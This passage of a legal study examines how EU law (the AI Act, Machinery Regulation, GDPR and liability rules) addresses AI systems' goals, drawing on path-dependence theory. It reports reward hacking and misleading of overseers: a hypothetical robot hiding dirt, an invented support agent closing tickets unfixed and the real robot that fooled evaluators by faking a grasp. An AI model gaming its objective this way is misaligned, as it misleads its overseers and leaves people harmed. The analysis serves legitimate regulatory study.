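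*Market surveillance* begins once the product is on sale. National authorities can test it, demand the technical file and order the manufacturer to recall it.

The AI Act applies this procedure to two groups of high-risk systems. The first is AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The second is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as selecting job applicants and scoring people's credit. Most providers in the second group assess their own systems, although some biometric systems need assessment by a notified body.

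### The maker's purpose and other people's habits

A manufacturer can test a product only if it knows what the product is for. The AI Act therefore defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, specifies this use in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the current text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definition.

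A system's intended purpose helps determine whether it is high-risk. A program that ranks texts may be high-risk if the provider sells it for choosing job applicants, but not if the provider sells it for sorting recipes. The Act defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so tests measure the system against the provider's own description of that purpose.

A provider cannot escape responsibility by describing the intended purpose narrowly. It must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. If children in the hospital are likely to ride on the cleaning robot, the manufacturer has to consider that they may fall, even if the manual forbids riding. If the software that runs the lifts could send the robot to the wrong ward, the manufacturer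 has to consider that too.

In product law the relevant purpose is the manufacturer's, while in the GDPR it is the controller's. Neither law treats a robot's behaviour as evidence that the robot has its own purpose.

Kaminski and Selbst observe that the Act's core rests on the assumption that one organisation develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose. This assumption does not hold for general-purpose AI, and legislators wrote separate rules for such models after the release of ChatGPT.

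### From an ethical principle to a CE mark

In their final guidelines, the experts wanted developers to take a preventive approach to risk, so that AI systems would "reliably behave as intended" and cause as little unexpected harm as possible. Lift manufacturers would already be familiar with this approach.

But the similarity is weak evidence of borrowing from product safety law, because doctors and engineers also try to prevent harm. Some of the experts may have had that law in mind, but their text does not show it.

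Product law's influence on the Commission is much easier to document. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI and a separate report on safety and liability. According to the white paper, feedback on the experts' checklist showed that existing law already reflected several of the seven requirements but, in many sectors, did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The Commission proposed compulsory rules for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote biometric identification. Providers would have to pass a conformity assessment before selling their systems, and the Commission wanted to build this into existing product procedures.

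The proposal for the AI Act followed in April 2021. In its explanatory memorandum, the Commission stated that it had derived the requirements for high-risk systems from the expert group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. It took the procedure from the New Legislative Framework. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the final text published by the Council of the EU, states in recital 9 that the rules for high-risk systems should be consistent with that framework.

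The Commission took most of the content of the AI Act's requirements from the 2019 guidelines and their form from product law. Anyone who reads the 2019 list in light of the AI Act could easily conclude that the content came from product law too.

The Commission did not turn every property on the list into a duty. The requirements for high-risk systems include no article on societal and environmental well-being, which the Act leaves largely to voluntary codes of conduct. This may be because a notified body can test whether a system withstands faulty inputs, but can hardly test a single product's effect on society before it is sold.

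### Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act

The seven articles differ in how much they owe to product law and how much they protect people's rights.

| Article | What the provider must do | Counterpart in product law | Rights content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: Risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | The manufacturer's risk assessment | Covers risks to fundamental rights, and effects on children and vulnerable groups |
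| 10: Data | Use suitable data and examine them for bias | No close counterpart | Strong, since it aims partly to prevent unlawful discrimination |
| 11: Technical documentation | Compile a file on the system's design, data and tests | The technical file | Slight |
| 12: Logs | Build the system so that it records events automatically | Traceability rules, loosely | Slight, though logs can help to reconstruct how a system treated someone |
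| 13: Information for deployers | Supply instructions that state the intended purpose, accuracy and known risks | Instructions and warnings | Moderate, since they may have to report how well the system works for particular groups |
| 14: Human oversight | Let people monitor, override and stop the system | Emergency stops, for part of it | Strong where the system makes or supports decisions about people |
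| 15: Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve a suitable level, declare the accuracy, and protect against errors and attacks | Performance and reliability requirements | Moderate, since systems that keep learning must not reinforce their own bias |

Articles 9, 11 and 13 are the clearest cases of product law. A manufacturer of medical devices already assesses risks, keeps a technical file and writes instructions, so its main new task is to cover AI and fundamental rights in them. In Article 13, the form of product law also changed an ethical requirement. The experts' transparency requirement was meant for the people who deal with a system, whereas Article 13 covers the information one business gives another. A rejected job applicant therefore has to rely on other provisions, such as Article 86 of the Act or Article 15 of the GDPR.

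Article 14 of the AI Act combines product safety and data protection most fully. A stop button is ordinary safety equipment, but the article also addresses people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These last two provisions are closer to Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions, than to typical product safety requirements.

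These articles would hardly affect the cleaning robot. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the European Union's Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, narrowed the term "safety component". A component now qualifies only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The software that stops the robot before it hits a patient would clearly qualify. The software that looks for dirt, which has learned to push dirt under the cabinet, probably would not, because its purpose is to clean floors.

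### Machines that keep learning

Product law traditionally deals with products such as lifts, which wear out but do not learn after they leave the factory. In its safety report of February 2020, the Commission discussed the difficulty posed by products that do learn, and considered a new assessment for those whose autonomous behaviour changes the use the manufacturer originally intended.

The Machinery Regulation of 2023, which replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 2027, has rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic". The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of that behaviour or logic. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must always be possible to correct the machine to keep it safe. If a safety function relies on self-evolving machine learning,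 the manufacturer must involve a notified body in the conformity assessment. Where relevant, the machine should also be able to inform its operators of its planned actions and the reasons for them.

The rule on defined tasks lets product legislators regulate learned behaviour without describing every movement in advance. The robot would break the rule if it left its corridor and drove into an operating theatre, because it would be outside its movement space. But the robot that hides dirt stays in the corridor and appears to be cleaning, so an inspector would have to argue that pushing dirt under furniture is outside its task. Even if that argument succeeded, the regulation's safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. The rule limits where a machine may act and what job it may do, but does not require the manufacturer to find out what the machine works towards while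 doing that job.

The Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies after someone has suffered harm. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts assess this, they must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

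Suppose the robot learned in the hospital that it earned more points by racing past the beds, and knocked a patient over. The manufacturer would struggle to defend itself by arguing that the robot drove carefully when it left the factory. The patient would have to prove the defect, her injury and the connection between them, but not what goal the robot was pursuing. Legal presumptions would give her some help if the case was technically complex. The hospital could not claim compensation for its dirty floors under the directive, because only natural persons can.

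### How far does "behaves as intended" cover a wrong goal?

On an ordinary reading, a robot that hides dirt does not behave as intended, because the company intended it to clean. The AI Act's definition of performance leads to the same result, since the robot does not achieve its intended purpose. A wrong goal can therefore count as a failure in the language of product law, and an authority that found one in a high-risk system would have a reason to object.

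The flaw in the robot's training objective is hard to discover. Under Article 9, the provider must test a high-risk system against metrics and thresholds that it defined beforehand and that suit the system's intended purpose. If the provider chose the share of pictures without visible dirt as its metric, the test would have the same flaw as the training objective, and the robot would pass with a high score.

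The other concepts in the Act don't fit the case well either. Reasonably foreseeable misuse concerns what people or other systems do with a product, but the robot hides dirt even when everyone uses it properly. A *substantial modification*, which can require a new conformity assessment, is an unplanned change after sale that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A robot that started to hide dirt after a few months in the hospital might meet this definition, but one that learned to do so before its first sale would not, because its behavior would not have changed since. An inspector who compared copies of that robot to look for faulty ones would also miss the problem, because every copy would behave the same way.

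There is a good argument that Article 9 still covers part of the problem. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and researchers have documented many cases of systems that exploit their training objective. A provider that used reinforcement learning and never checked for this could be ignoring a known risk. The harmonised standards could also make such checks a normal part of risk management. But the duty covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider could meet it without checking for wrong goals that threaten none of these.

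The European Union has since gone beyond the maker's intention in one case. From 2 December 2026, a provider may not market a system intended to produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems for which such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the provider has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it, such as training the system to refuse. A manual that describes the system as a general image generator is therefore not enough of a defence. The legislators could regulate what a system does regardless of its stated purpose because they knew which outcome they wanted to prevent. This would be harder for wrong goals in general, because nobody can list all the outcomes in advance.

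### Can a safety procedure protect rights?

Lasmar Almada and Petit (2025) argue in *The EU AI Act* that the Act combines two traditions of EU law, product safety and fundamental rights, and may fail if it does not account for the structural differences between them. They attribute part of the problem to institutional path dependence, and warn that the Act may protect neither safety nor fundamental rights well enough.

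The traditions differ in how they deal with harm that remains after precautions. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A manufacturer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone's hand, add a guard, and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable. It is much harder to set an acceptable rate at which a hiring program rejects people because of their ethnic origin, since each of them has a right to equal treatment. Kaminski and Selbst think that quantitative methods can work well for physical safety but not for human rights. They add that the Act's approach arguably treats some remaining harm to fundamental rights as acceptable.

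A second difficulty is that the Act stretches the logic of product safety into areas such as human rights, where conventional conformity assessment may not work well, according to *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament. A laboratory can measure how much force a bumper absorbs, but there is no comparable measurement for whether a person overseeing a hiring program has a real chance to disagree with it. If a standard specifies one anyway, private standards organisations will have made a decision about rights. Kaminski and Selbst therefore call the Act a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and much softer technical standards inside.

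The main reply to these criticisms is that a familiar scheme can be enforced. Manufacturers, testing organisations and national authorities have worked with the New Legislative Framework for years, whereas the 2019 guidelines were voluntary. An authority can order a system off the market without waiting for a victim to sue, which matters because rejected applicants often don't know that a program treated them unfairly. The Act also leaves existing rights in place, so they can still rely on non-discrimination and data protection law. Under the 2026 amendments, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority.

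This reply is convincing for documentation, logs and instructions, which an inspector can check, but less so for bias and human oversight, where the inspector first needs to know how much is enough. The standards meant to specify this are late.

### Later dates and missing standards

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards on ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, by the end of April 2025. The organisations missed that deadline. A draft on quality management went out for public comment in October 2025. When the legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, they cited the delayed standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

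| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Articles 9 to 15 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Articles 9 to 15 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
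| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

In November 2025, the Commission proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with final deadlines in case the standards took too long. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin even if the standards are not ready. Providers would then have to show compliance in some other way, without the presumption of conformity that comes from following the standards.

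Older systems also have an advantage. A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can generally keep selling that model without meeting Articles 9 to 15 until it significantly changes the design.

Few of the AI Act's provisions will apply directly to machines, because the legislators moved the Machinery Regulation to another part of the Act's annexes. The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are harmonised standards for AI in machinery, manufacturers may rely on those for the AI Act. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an article by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, no such machinery standards are available yet.

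## Where do the official texts mention a system's goals, and what do they require of them?

The official texts mention a system's goals mainly in their definitions of AI, which set no standard for those goals. The AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to document what they designed the system to optimise, and it bans some manipulative systems whatever their objective. Only the rules for the most capable general-purpose models require anyone to assess whether a system departs from what people intend.

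### Goals in the definitions of AI

In its AI strategy of April 2018, the Commission defined AI as systems that analyse their environment and act, with some autonomy, "to achieve specific goals". The High-Level Expert Group on AI used that sentence as the starting point for its own definition. It explained that intelligence is a vague concept, so AI researchers mostly work with rationality, the ability to choose the best action for reaching a goal with the resources available. On this view, a definition of AI almost has to mention goals, because an action can only be best relative to a goal.

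The experts used the word "goal" in two senses without noting the difference. In most of their paper, a goal is something a human gives the system, such as a clean floor. In their account of reinforcement learning, the system's goal is to collect as much reward as possible, which for the cleaning robot would mean earning points for pictures without visible dirt. They also described a learning system as one that finds out through its own perception how successful an action was, so a robot with a camera would judge its work by the picture.

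The same group wrote in its draft ethics guidelines that current AI needs scientists and engineers to "precisely specify its targets". The robot's rule about points is such a target. But the definition paper presents machine learning as a way to handle problems that nobody can specify precisely. Engineers who use it therefore often have to pick an exact target to stand in for a vague wish, and a system can meet the target without fulfilling the wish.

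The OECD's 2019 definition also presupposed that people set the goals. It covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives", and the Commission used the same phrase in its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. In November 2023 the OECD's member countries approved a new version that replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The legislators copied the new wording into Article 3(1) of the AI Act.

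The OECD (2024) explained the new definition in a memorandum the following March. It distinguished four kinds of objectives.

| Kind of objective | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | A developer writes it into the system | A program that plays to win a game |
| Implicit in rules | People write rules without stating the aim behind them | A driving system that stops at red lights, which serves to avoid accidents |
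| Implicit in training data | The system learns to imitate the data | A language model that produces plausible answers |
| Not fully known in advance | The system works it out during use | A recommendation system that gradually learns a user's tastes |

The OECD said it revised its definition to settle what counts as an AI system under its recommendation. A definition limited to human-defined objectives might have left it unclear whether language models were covered, since their developers do not write down an aim for each answer. The revision extended the rules to systems whose goals nobody chose but added no rule about such goals.

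### Objectives and intended purpose in the AI Act

According to Recital 12 of the AI Act, a system's objectives may differ from its intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give the fullest official explanation of the difference. Objectives are internal to the system and concern the tasks it performs, whereas the intended purpose is externally oriented and includes the setting in which people use the system.

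The Commission gives the example of a company's virtual assistant. Its objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately and with few failures, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with its work. Whether the assistant fulfils that purpose also depends on the documents, the instructions for use and how the company fits the assistant into its customer service.

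The Commission also distinguished explicit from implicit objectives. A developer encodes an explicit objective directly, for instance as a reward for the system to accumulate. Nobody states an implicit objective, but an observer may deduce it from the system's behaviour or underlying assumptions. It may arise from the training data or from the system's interaction with its surroundings. The Commission has therefore officially recognised a concept almost the same as a system's own goals.

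The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system are meant to help companies find out whether their software is one. Objectives are one of the definition's seven elements, but this element probably excludes very little software, because almost any program can be said to have an objective. An assistant that gives accurate answers and one that invents convincing answers both have objectives, and both are AI systems. The provider's duties depend on other articles of the Act.

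The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the 2026 amendments to Article 3 begin at point 14, on safety components, so they left the definition of an AI system in point 1 unchanged.

### "Ethical purpose" and two overlooked sentences

The "ethical purpose" in the expert group's draft of December 2018 belonged to the people who develop and use AI, not to the system. The draft's "business model transparency" also concerned human intentions, and meant that people should know what those who develop a system and put it to use intend.

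A footnote on autonomy describes five levels, from programs that react to a stimulus to machines that must understand the rules and conventions of their surroundings. At the fourth level a system can choose its own actions or plans, but only "given a (set of) goals". Here too, the experts took more autonomy to mean more freedom in how to reach a goal that someone else had set.

Two sentences elsewhere in the draft concern what a system works towards. In its discussion of human oversight, the High-Level Expert Group on AI wanted AI systems to keep behaving as intended "when feedback signals become sparser". For example, a cleaning robot may receive points every minute while it is trained in the factory and none in the hospital where it is used. If it has learned to follow walls instead of looking for dirt, this may become apparent only in the hospital. The group did not explain how a developer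 could check for this before the robot leaves the factory.

The other sentence, under respect for human autonomy, requires systems whose task is to help a user to support that user's preferences and to make the user's well-being, as the user defines it, central to how they function. This requirement concerns whose interests a system serves. In the final guidelines, user autonomy replaced well-being as the central principle. A developer can respect autonomy by informing users and letting them refuse, without considering the system's goals.

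### Two provisions that refer to what a system is for

Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the technical file for a high-risk system must describe, among many other things, "what the system is designed to optimise for". The maker of a hiring program trained to predict supervisors' ratings, for example, would have to say so in the file, where an inspector could read it.

The entry on a system's objective makes a bad training objective easier to find. But the Act sets no standard for the entry itself, so an inspector who objects to it must show that it leads to a breach of another article. The entry also describes only the design, so if the system learned something else in training, the file could be correct and still not show it.

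Article 5 of the Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Although this binding prohibition mentions an objective, an authority that can show the effect doesn't need to prove what the system was working towards. This makes the ban easier to enforce, but it also means the ban does little to make anyone investigate a system's goals.

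### A support agent that closes tickets

An invented case shows how the main legal tests apply to a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. A software company trains an AI agent to handle support requests and sells it to a broadband provider. The agent answers customers, changes settings on their connections and closes the ticket when it has finished. Its training objective is to maximise the number of tickets marked resolved, and the agent marks them itself. It has learned that sending a polite message and closing the ticket earns as much reward as fixing the problem and takes less time.

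In one month it handles 1,000 tickets, half of them from women and half from men.

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Marked resolved and fixed | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Marked resolved but not fixed | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Left open for staff | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The broadband provider sees 900 resolved tickets. A third of those customers still have a faulty connection.

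OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a real system that scored well on its measure without doing its task. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was closer to the desired behaviour. A program learned from the answers to predict which behaviour people would prefer, and the robot trained to score well on that prediction. In one experiment, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

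The people in that experiment oversaw the robot and could have rejected any clip. They approved the wrong behaviour because it looked right on the screen, just as a manager at the broadband provider would approve of 900 resolved tickets.

### Purpose limitation

The broadband provider is the controller of its customers' data. It collects their names, messages and connection records to provide support, and the agent uses the data for nothing else. Applying the GDPR's rule means comparing the purpose of collection with the purpose of use. Both are support here, so the agent passes that test. The test does not cover the agent's tendency to close tickets without repairs, because that is not the controller's purpose.

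If the software company used the tickets to train its next model, it would have to justify that use separately. It might well succeed again, depending on its reasons and the effects on customers.

The GDPR's accuracy principle fits the case better. It requires controllers to keep personal data accurate, and the word "resolved" in a customer's file is arguably personal data. The word is wrong for 300 customers, and each of them could demand a correction. That would fix the files of those who complained, but it would not oblige the provider to find out why the agent keeps making the same mistake.

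### Non-discrimination

A court looking for indirect discrimination would first compare results. The agent fixes 60 per cent of women's problems (300 of 500) and 60 per cent of men's, a ratio of 1.0, so it passes. Without a particular disadvantage for one group, the provider has nothing to justify, and no court would consider whether the provider could have trained the agent on a better objective.

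More refined measures give the same answer. Let D = 1 mean that the agent marks a ticket resolved, and Y = 1 that it has fixed the problem. Equalised odds holds, because the agent closes all the fixed tickets and the same share of the unfixed ones for both groups:

P(D = 1 | Y = 0, women) = 150 / 200 = 0.75 = P(D = 1 | Y = 0, men)

Calibration holds too, since 300 of the 450 tickets marked resolved are actually fixed for women, and the same is true for men. An auditor could compute every common fairness measure and find no difference, because the agent misleads women and men at the same rate.

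The result changes if the same 300 false closures are split unevenly between women and men. If 200 affect women and 100 affect men, while the agent still closes 450 tickets in each group, it fixes 250 of 500 problems (50 per cent) for women and 350 of 500 (70 per cent) for men, a ratio of about 0.71. The provider would have to justify this difference and would struggle to, because an agent trained on confirmed repairs would serve the provider's aim better.

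The provider could also remove the disparity by having the agent falsely close another 100 of the men's tickets. The agent would then fix 50 per cent of problems in both groups, and the ratio would return to 1.0. Equality law alone would not prohibit this, although 100 more customers would be left without a repair.

### Product law

Ordinary customer support is not one of the AI Act's high-risk uses. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the Act, chatbots fall into a category with transparency duties under Article 50. The software company complies if the agent tells customers they are dealing with an AI system. To consider the case most favorable to product law, we can assume that the duties for high-risk systems apply anyway.

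The software company would have to define its metrics before testing and declare the agent's accuracy in the instructions. If it chooses the share of tickets marked as resolved and declares 90 per cent, the agent passes a test in which it marks 900 of 1,000 tickets as resolved. It passes because of the choice of metric. The result would have been 60 per cent if the company had counted actual repairs, and 70 per cent if it had counted tickets with the correct status, including the 100 that the agent rightly left open.

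The company could choose the first figure without being dishonest, because ticket systems record the status automatically, whereas someone has to ask the customer whether the connection works.

### Where somebody could still find the fault

The AI Act's risk management duty requires metrics that suit the system's intended purpose, so an inspector could object to a number that the agent produces about itself, which is a poor measure of whether it has helped anyone. The objection is strongest if the fault endangers people. Some older customers may have an emergency call button that relies on their broadband, and wrongly closing their fault report could leave them unable to call for help, a risk the company should foresee. The duty probably does not apply to a customer who merely cannot watch films, since it covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

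Monitoring after sale is more promising. Article 72 obliges providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use. If the company collects only ticket statuses, it will see 90 per cent resolved every month. If it phones ten randomly chosen customers whose tickets were marked resolved, it will almost certainly discover the problem. A third of customers with resolved tickets still have a faulty connection, so the chance that all ten have working ones is about (2/3)^10, or 1.7 per cent.

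This calculation is also a good argument against a goal requirement for such a simple system. If the software company can easily ask customers whether the repair worked, it does not need a theory of the agent's goals. It could then retrain the agent to maximise the number of customers who confirm the repair. But the retrained agent might learn to ask for confirmation while the connection happens to be working, or to make reopening a ticket tedious, and somebody would have to think of these possibilities and test for them. The case for a goal requirement is stronger for systems whose results are harder to check.

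Liability law would cover some of the consequences. The 2024 Product Liability Directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of private data, so it could help an older customer who fell and could not call an ambulance. It does not cover a month without internet, although the customer may have a claim under her contract with the broadband provider.

Consumer law is probably the greatest legal risk for the broadband provider. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 prohibits false information about after-sales assistance if it is likely to affect a consumer's economic decisions. A customer who believes her connection works may stay with the provider instead of switching. An authority would not have to prove anyone meant to deceive her. The AI Act's ban on manipulation would rarely apply, because it requires significant harm.

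The provider could respond to a consumer authority's order by having the agent close tickets without comment. The false messages would stop, but the agent's behaviour would still be directed at closing tickets.

### Alignment as a risk in the most capable models

The AI Act has stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate such a model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Recital 110 includes unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" among these risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyber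 attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Code lists misalignment with human intent among the model tendencies that can give rise to such risks, so a developer that follows it has to investigate what its model tends to do as well as what it can do. But the Code treats misalignment as a source of risk, which the developer weighs against acceptance criteria it defines itself, and the harm must be large enough to matter across the EU. If the support agent ran on such a model, 300 unrepaired broadband connections would almost certainly be too small a harm to count.

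## What do path dependence and legal transplant theory predict about AI rules?

If path dependence explains the missing goal requirement, we would expect the listed requirements to come from earlier law, and lists written without the same legal models to look different. We would also expect that the drafters overlooked goals or had no heading for them, and that lawmakers who took up goals later fitted them into older legal forms. Legal transplant theory, which studies how rules move from one legal system or field to another, adds that a rule's meaning may change when it moves. Other explanations predict some of the same things, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the predictions differ.

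### The keyboard and the steam car

Economists developed the idea of path dependence partly to explain why people keep using a technology after the reasons for choosing it have gone. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses the typewriter keyboard as its example. Around 1870 Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine so that its typebars would jam less often. By 1880 there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rivals soon sold typewriters that had no typebars to jam, some with a more sensible keyboard.

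In David's account, QWERTY won because of touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and whose inventors adapted it to QWERTY from the start. Offices bought machines that typists could use, so new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. Retraining typists was expensive, while manufacturers could change their keys more and more cheaply. Between 1895 and 1905, the main producers of machines without typebars therefore began to offer QWERTY as an option.

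Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled this kind of story mathematically. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each must choose one of two new technologies and keep it. Half the buyers naturally prefer one technology and half the other. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, for instance because engineers learn from experience.

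This example uses invented numbers for petrol and steam, which Arthur mentions as rival ways to power early cars. Suppose p people have already bought a petrol car and s people have bought a steam car. The table shows how many points each car is worth to the next buyer.

| | Petrol car | Steam car |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers petrol | 10 + 2p | 5 + 2s |
| Buyer who prefers steam | 5 + 2p | 10 + 2s |

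Suppose a buyer who prefers steam values it at 10 points and petrol at 5 before any sales, and each earlier sale of either type adds 2 points to its value. If petrol leads by two sales to none, this buyer still buys steam, because petrol is worth only 9 points. If petrol leads by three to none, it is worth 11 points and the buyer switches. From then on everyone buys petrol, and each sale increases its lead. In general, a lead becomes permanent once it exceeds the strength of the natural preference divided by the gain from each earlier sale, which here is (10 − 5) / 2 = 2.5.

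The same six buyers can produce three different results, depending on the order in which they arrive.

| Order of arrival (P prefers petrol, S prefers steam) | Petrol cars sold | Steam cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| P, P, P, S, S, S | 6 | 0 |
| S, S, S, P, P, P | 0 | 6 |
| P, S, P, S, P, S | 3 | 3 (still undecided) |

With these numbers, there is a one in four chance that the first three buyers decide which technology wins, and on average it takes nine buyers. If each earlier sale added only 0.4 points, a technology would need a lead of 13 sales, which would take 169 buyers on average. In both cases one technology will almost certainly take the whole market, but nobody can tell from the buyers' preferences which one.

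In Arthur's model, early accidents have lasting effects only when a technology improves as more people adopt it. If earlier sales made no difference, buyers would follow their own preferences and the market would divide about equally. If adoption made a technology worse, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, the leader would lose its advantage. Even when adoption brings gains, both technologies can survive if those gains level off early enough.

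The technology that wins may also be the worse one. Suppose all buyers are alike, a petrol car is worth 10 + p points, and a steam car is worth 8 + 3s, where p and s are the numbers of petrol and steam cars already sold. The first buyer chooses petrol, and so does everyone after that. After ten sales, petrol is worth 20 points to the next buyer, but steam would have been worth 38 if the first ten had chosen it. A subsidy of just over 2 points would have persuaded the first buyer to choose steam, but the eleventh would need more than 12.

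In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, the journal version of the model, Arthur (1989) added that expectations can strengthen the effect. People may choose a technology because they think others will. Similarly, a company that expects the EU to regulate AI like other products may hire product safety specialists before any law requires it.

Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996), a critique of path dependence, accepts as obvious that the past influences the future, but disputes the stronger claim that people remain locked in to choices that are no longer appropriate. The keyboard's history is still disputed, although Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) found strong support for the view that QWERTY was path dependent. The seven European requirements for AI could be path dependent and still be good requirements.

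### What separates path dependence from influence

The political scientist Paul Pierson uses the term in a similarly strict way in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He contrasts it with a broad sense in which earlier events merely affect later ones. For example, if an organisation has recruited 40 per cent of its potential members, the significance of that figure depends on whether it used to have 100 per cent or 10. In Pierson's narrower sense, each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely, because switching to a once-plausible alternative becomes harder.

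He illustrates this with an urn containing one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The chance of drawing red is 1/2 at first. If the first draw is red, the chance rises to 2/3, and after three red draws it is 4/5. Later draws matter much less. If the urn holds 60 red and 40 black balls, one more red draw raises the chance only from 60 to about 60.4 per cent.

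AI lists were written in a way that somewhat resembled this process. The AI4People researchers, whose principles the HLEG adapted, began by sorting principles from earlier documents, so a heading that was already common was more likely to appear again. Unlike someone drawing colours from an urn, drafters can add what is missing, as AI4People did with explicability, but it still matters whether the documents they read included anything about a system's goals.

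Pierson thinks politics is especially prone to path dependence because institutions resist change, people in power can use their power to strengthen their position, and it is often hard to tell whether a policy works. Customers stop buying a typewriter that jams, but a requirement missing from a list of trustworthy AI properties may not cause any visible problem for years.

Path dependence in the strict sense requires evidence that the original choice could have gone otherwise, that making it encouraged people to make it again, and that the alternatives became harder to adopt. Suppose the HLEG listed privacy because people dislike being watched, which is also why legislators protect personal data. The list would then resemble the GDPR only because the two had a common cause. Path dependence would be a better explanation if the experts had chosen the heading because companies already had data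 protection officers and procedures, and if every new privacy rule made those officers more valuable. To explain the missing goal requirement as well, one would have to show that these investments made it harder to add.

### Three kinds of path dependence in law

Hathaway's *Path Dependence in the Law* distinguishes three strands of path dependence theory. In one, which Arthur modelled, a choice becomes more attractive as it is repeated. The others come from biology and from rational choice theory, the study of how people with consistent preferences make decisions.

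In the biological strand of path dependence theory, change builds on what already exists, often in short bursts between long stable periods. On this view, lawmakers who must respond quickly to a new technology will adapt an old law. In the strand from rational choice theory, the order in which a group considers its options can decide the result. For example, if three drafters have room for one more requirement and vote on the options two at a time, the order of the votes can decide which requirement they add.

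| Drafter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | No addition | Well-being | Goals |
| Ben | Well-being | Goals | No addition |
| Clara | Goals | No addition | Well-being |

If the drafters first vote between well-being and adding nothing, Anna and Clara reject well-being. Ben and Clara then choose goals over adding nothing, so the list gets a goal requirement. If the drafters first vote between well-being and goals, Anna and Ben choose well-being, which then loses to adding nothing, so the list doesn't change. The drafters have the same preferences in both cases. The HLEG worked by consensus, so it cannot have followed this procedure exactly, but the order of its discussions could still have mattered.

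Precedent can also make lawyers less attentive. *The Path Dependence of the Law* argues that judges who see nothing new in a case have less need to justify their decision, so they may not notice that conditions have changed. If the same is true of lists of trustworthy AI properties, drafters who classed an AI system as just another product or use of data had little reason to ask what was different about it.

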